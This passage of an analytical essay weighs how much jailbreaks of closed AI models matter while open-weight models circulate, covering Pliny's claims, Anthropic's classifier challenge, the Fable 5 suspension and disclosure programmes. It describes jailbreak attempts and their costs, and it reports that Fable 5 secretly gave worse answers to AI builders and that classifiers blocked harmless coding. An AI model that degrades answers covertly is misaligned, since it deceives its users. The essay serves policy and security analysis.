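This is a real obstacle for a teenager with a laptop, but a weak one for anyone who can pay to rent servers. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that privately run AI agents could help organised criminals at many stages of an attack. These criminals might well prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can monitor or switch off. Amateurs are therefore the most likely to gain from a jailbreak, because they lack both the expertise to make up for a weaker model and the equipment to run a strong one.

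### The time that defenders gain

A lag of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let selected organisations find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. A working jailbreak of a closed model undermines this head start because it gives attackers the same ability while defenders are still fixing vulnerabilities. The lag therefore counts against the argument that circulating weights make jailbreaks moot, even though it will end.

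One developer's *A year to fix security* said that frontier models could find and fix flaws quickly, and that the hard part was getting the fixes onto people's machines. It warned that the defenders' programmes were "running out of time" now that GLM-5.3's lighter version was available.

### Whether GLM-5.3 has done much harm

Lambert has a different reason for thinking people exaggerate the danger. In *GLM-5.3*, which Blanco (2026) dates to 6 October 2026, he wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He also argued that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden leap in risk.

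If Lambert is right, jailbreaks of models at that level also matter less, because the capability does less damage than people feared rather than because open models are equally good.

The lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3 is strong evidence against the prediction that criminals would cripple essential services within weeks, because everyone would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against a rise in thefts and break-ins. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, outsiders can't inspect the logs on a private computer, and a serious attack can take months to prepare or discover, so public evidence tying such crimes to GLM-5.3 would be scarce even if the model had helped.

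Later that month, widely used software, including PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab, had a rush of critical vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but admitted that he was "nervous about it" and was not a security expert. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs.

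Lambert also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it. Black October is also inconclusive, because defenders may have found a disclosed vulnerability first, and the disclosures alone don't show which models were involved.

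### An illustration with a five-month lag

If every closed model were exactly five months ahead of the best open one, a jailbreak unlocked all of a model's abilities, and attackers could afford to run any open model, then jailbreaking a new closed model would give attackers abilities they couldn't get from open models for only the first five months after its release. These assumptions are too simple, but they show how much a jailbreak's value to attackers depends on when it happens.

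| Jailbreak | How long it gives attackers an advantage |
|---|---|
| Found on release day, fixed in two weeks | two weeks |
| Found on release day, never fixed | five months |
| Found in a year-old model | no time at all |

The argument that circulating weights make jailbreaks moot holds for the year-old model, because open models overtook it seven months ago. It doesn't hold for the new model, where both jailbreaks give attackers an advantage until the jailbreak is fixed or an open model catches up. That advantage lasts about eleven times as long for the unfixed jailbreak as for the one fixed in two weeks.

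Two weeks can still be long enough to do lasting damage, because an attacker who uses them to find an unknown flaw or steal passwords keeps the results after the company fixes the jailbreak. The five-month limit also applies only if the jailbreak works on just one model. If the same method works on each successor, attackers stay five months ahead of the open models until the company fixes it.

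## How these developers judge the laboratories' complaints

In public, AI companies have mostly disputed how serious jailbreaks are. They have objected less often to what jailbreakers do, such as publishing a working method before anyone can fix it. Hartford and Weidmann do not appear to have commented on these disputes, so criticism of the companies' complaints comes mainly from Pliny and from people who sympathise with open models but aren't known for building them.

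### Rules, bans and bounties

OpenAI bans accounts that break its usage policies, and its examples of violations include sexual content, violence and scams. Testing a jailbreak can easily break such policies, because showing that it works usually means asking for something forbidden. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn that the legal protections companies offer to good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

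OpenAI has opposed Pliny and accepted Pliny's help. The company took down the jailbroken chatbot that Pliny put on OpenAI's website in 2024, but Pliny has worked with it on security, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), citing TIME magazine. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in a competition to find new risks in them. Pliny announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately, Dataconomy (2025) reported. Publishing it probably did little harm, since anyone could download the models and remove their refusals.

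Social networks have restricted jailbreakers too. In December 2025, Reddit closed a forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT and gave no warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Around the same time, Pliny noticed that X's new terms, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, explicitly forbade jailbreaking. xAI, which makes the Grok models, owned X, so X's rule was closer to a laboratory's own policy than Reddit's closure of the forum was.

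OpenAI and Anthropic also pay people to find jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the two companies were the only leading developers with a specific way to report one. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be admitted to a programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on secret criteria. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers from discussing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic (2025) said it had made one of its bounties invitation-only so it could give participants timely feedback.

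Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

Keeping a jailbreak secret until the company fixes it protects the public, because attackers could otherwise use the method in the meantime. After the fix, secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation, although the method may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers warn other affected companies straight away, and describe their findings in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. That seems a better rule than permanent silence or immediate publication.

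### Anthropic's challenge in February 2025

Anthropic tested its safety classifiers by inviting people to break them. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, though the prototype also refused too many harmless questions. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break an improved version. To succeed, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

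In Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny recalled being about four levels in when the website developed a fault. VentureBeat reported that the fault let Pliny and others move to later questions without jailbreaking the model. According to Latent Space's summary of the episode, Pliny also complained about faulty judging and shifting goals, called on Anthropic to publish the data, and did not take part in the $30,000 bounty.

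The complaint about judging was fair, but the errors were far too few to explain why almost everyone failed. Anthropic found that its automated grader, itself a Claude model, had refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if Anthropic had rerun the grader.

In all, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four cleared every question in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 and thanked the winners by name, and it did not complain about Pliny in its account.

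Pliny's request for the data is harder to judge. Other developers could have used the attempts to improve their defences, and most participants were unpaid. But attackers could have learned from the same records which methods succeeded. Anthropic could have published the failed attempts with less risk, though even those might have given attackers useful ideas.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, whose classifiers pass sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced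 no universal jailbreak.

The next day Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and called its safeguards "authoritarian". An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the claim, saying that some of the answers Pliny posted did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The spokesperson also said that nearly all language models are known to be vulnerable to users getting past the model's own refusals, and that doing so leaves the separate classifiers in place. Anthropic counts something as a true jailbreak only if it gets past the core safeguards and gives real help with a dangerous activity.

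That is a narrower meaning of "jailbreak" than usual. If a jailbreak is any prompt that gets past a safeguard, Pliny may well have found one. But Anthropic had the better argument about whether it was dangerous, provided its description of the answers was accurate. Pliny also published what were supposedly the hidden instructions that Anthropic gives Fable 5. Anthropic later wrote that it doesn't try to prevent people from extracting such instructions and publishes them itself.

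On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, so Pliny does not appear to have been responsible, despite the timing. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to officials about advanced models in general, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

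Anthropic objected more strongly to the government's decision than to Pliny's announcement. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law.

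Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the controls kept both Americans and foreigners from a capability they could get by downloading an open-weight model.

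The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Moussouris's criticism

Anthropic sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had mostly got the model to do ordinary defensive work, repairing flawed code and testing the repairs. She thought nobody could block that work without making the model worse for defenders. She also argued that export controls couldn't cover foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable and Mythos within months.

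She accepted that the jailbreak was easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the government's hostility to Anthropic had influenced its decision.

Moussouris was only partly satisfied when the model came back. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that the new classifier would send defenders to a weaker model during routine work, while attackers kept using other tools. Most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5. She compared the episode to the 1990s, when American export rules led browsers to use weak encryption that attackers could break. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct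 defenders and raise computing costs.

Her argument is strongest for difficult defensive work, where Fable 5 can do things that Opus 4.8 can't, and weaker for simple repairs. If Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon test, a defender whom the classifier sends to Opus 4.8 loses little more than some time on that task. Anthropic's finding that weaker models were good enough therefore counts against the export controls, but it also means that defenders lose less from the stricter classifier.

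### Whether safeguards are for show

When a Latent Space host compared some safeguards to "security theater", Pliny agreed. Pliny called it a waste of time to connect them with safety, because any experienced attacker would quickly switch to another model, and thought they mainly helped a company with publicity and business customers. Pliny made OBLITERATUS and so counts as one of these developers, but is mainly known as a jailbreaker.

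Anthropic replies that several layers of safeguards make attacks slower and more expensive, even if none is perfect. When it ran 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts against a Claude model in 2025, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic designed both the attacks and the defence, so independent tests are more informative.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. A difference that large is hard to explain if safeguards are only for show.

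But the same figures support Pliny's point about switching. An attacker who can't afford to jailbreak Fable 5 can use Grok for any task Grok is able to do, so good safeguards on one model help most when that model can do something the poorly protected ones can't. An organised criminal group could also afford $14,000, and skilled testers may do much better than FAR.AI did. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that AISI had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking within hours.

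### The cost to honest users

Hartford and Hugging Face had already described refusals getting in the way of lawful work. The people who made this complaint about Fable 5 do not speak for open-model developers. Moussouris is a security expert, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, is a sympathetic commentator. Willison (2026) drew on her account and called the ban absurd because security flaws are the most important kind of bug for a coding model to fix.

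Anthropic largely concedes the point. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company expected this to frustrate users but thought it was necessary to make the model's other abilities widely available. It said that most of the reported jailbreaks only got the model to answer requests within this margin and did not unlock its dangerous abilities.

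That defence is reasonable if the margin shrinks as the classifiers improve. It also means that many reported jailbreaks only restore answers an honest user should have had anyway. Anthropic can't easily call such jailbreaks harmless and also treat them as serious misconduct, and it has mostly avoided doing so.

### Local models and business motives

Another criticism is that bans drive researchers to models on their own machines. No open-model developer appears to have said quite that in public. The closest example is Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable local model ready, but Hugging Face was responding to blocked requests, not banned accounts. The criticism applies to researchers who want a particular answer, since another model may provide it, but not to those who study Claude's safeguards, because they can't do that on a copy of Qwen and a ban ends their research.

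Anthropic now offers these researchers a better way to report jailbreaks. Since Fable 5 returned, anyone can report a hacking-related jailbreak of the model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, and Anthropic still runs a closed programme for weapons-related jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the two programmes differ because of pressure from the export controls rather than the severity of the risk.

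Weidmann, who built a tool for open models, came closest to accusing the companies of protecting their own position when he objected to a handful of firms deciding what AI may say. Fable 5's behavior gave this suspicion some support. *Behold Mythos!* says the model refuses requests related to distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers, and gives worse answers to people building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the model didn't tell those people it was giving them worse answers. Anthropic estimated that this hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics thought a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't.

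Limiting distillation protects Anthropic's business, whatever else it does, and hiding a restriction makes the reason for it harder to check. But this is weak evidence that companies exaggerate the danger of jailbreaks. In June 2026 Anthropic insisted that both Pliny's and Amazon's findings were minor, because a serious jailbreak could lose it customers or its right to sell the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies are mainly tempted to understate how serious a jailbreak is. A company has more to gain from stressing the danger of a competitor's open weights than the failure of its own safeguards.

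### How Anthropic would score a jailbreak

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score is based on four criteria and runs from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

| Criterion | Higher score | Lower score |
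|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | speeds up even experts at a dangerous task | existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | one method works for many kinds of attack | works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | works on the first or second try | needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | already public | takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

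Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

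This reasoning underlies the claim that circulating weights make jailbreaks moot. Anthropic has accepted the principle, but not that open models are good enough for it to apply generally. It applied to the Amazon finding, because Kimi K2.7 could do the same work. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might have been very different, because the best open models were still months behind and the gap was sometimes large.

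The Amazon finding would probably score 0 on this scale, yet Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique and accepted more false alarms as a result. It did so while working closely with the government, which suggests that getting the model back mattered more than the risk from the technique.

A complaint about a jailbreaker's conduct is relevant to severity when it concerns discoverability, or how easily others can find the jailbreak. Publishing a method that adds real capability makes it more dangerous, so a company has good reason to object. If the method adds no real capability, publishing it causes embarrassment but little harm. However, companies still grade the jailbreaks of their own models, so the person who decides whether a complaint is justified may work for the company making it.

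### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but declined to publish it, for fear of "more model bans". Pliny's stated worry was people losing access to models, as they had lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, rather than attackers using the method. If the jailbreak was real and powerful, keeping it secret still lowered the risk of misuse.

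Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the claim since. FAR.AI's results, published five days later, don't settle it, because failing to find a cheap universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearing house that would check such reports, give every affected company time to fix the problem and later credit the finder. It could have tested Pliny's claim without making the method public. But it would notify the relevant government bodies at the same time as the companies, so a jailbreaker who fears another ban might not use it.
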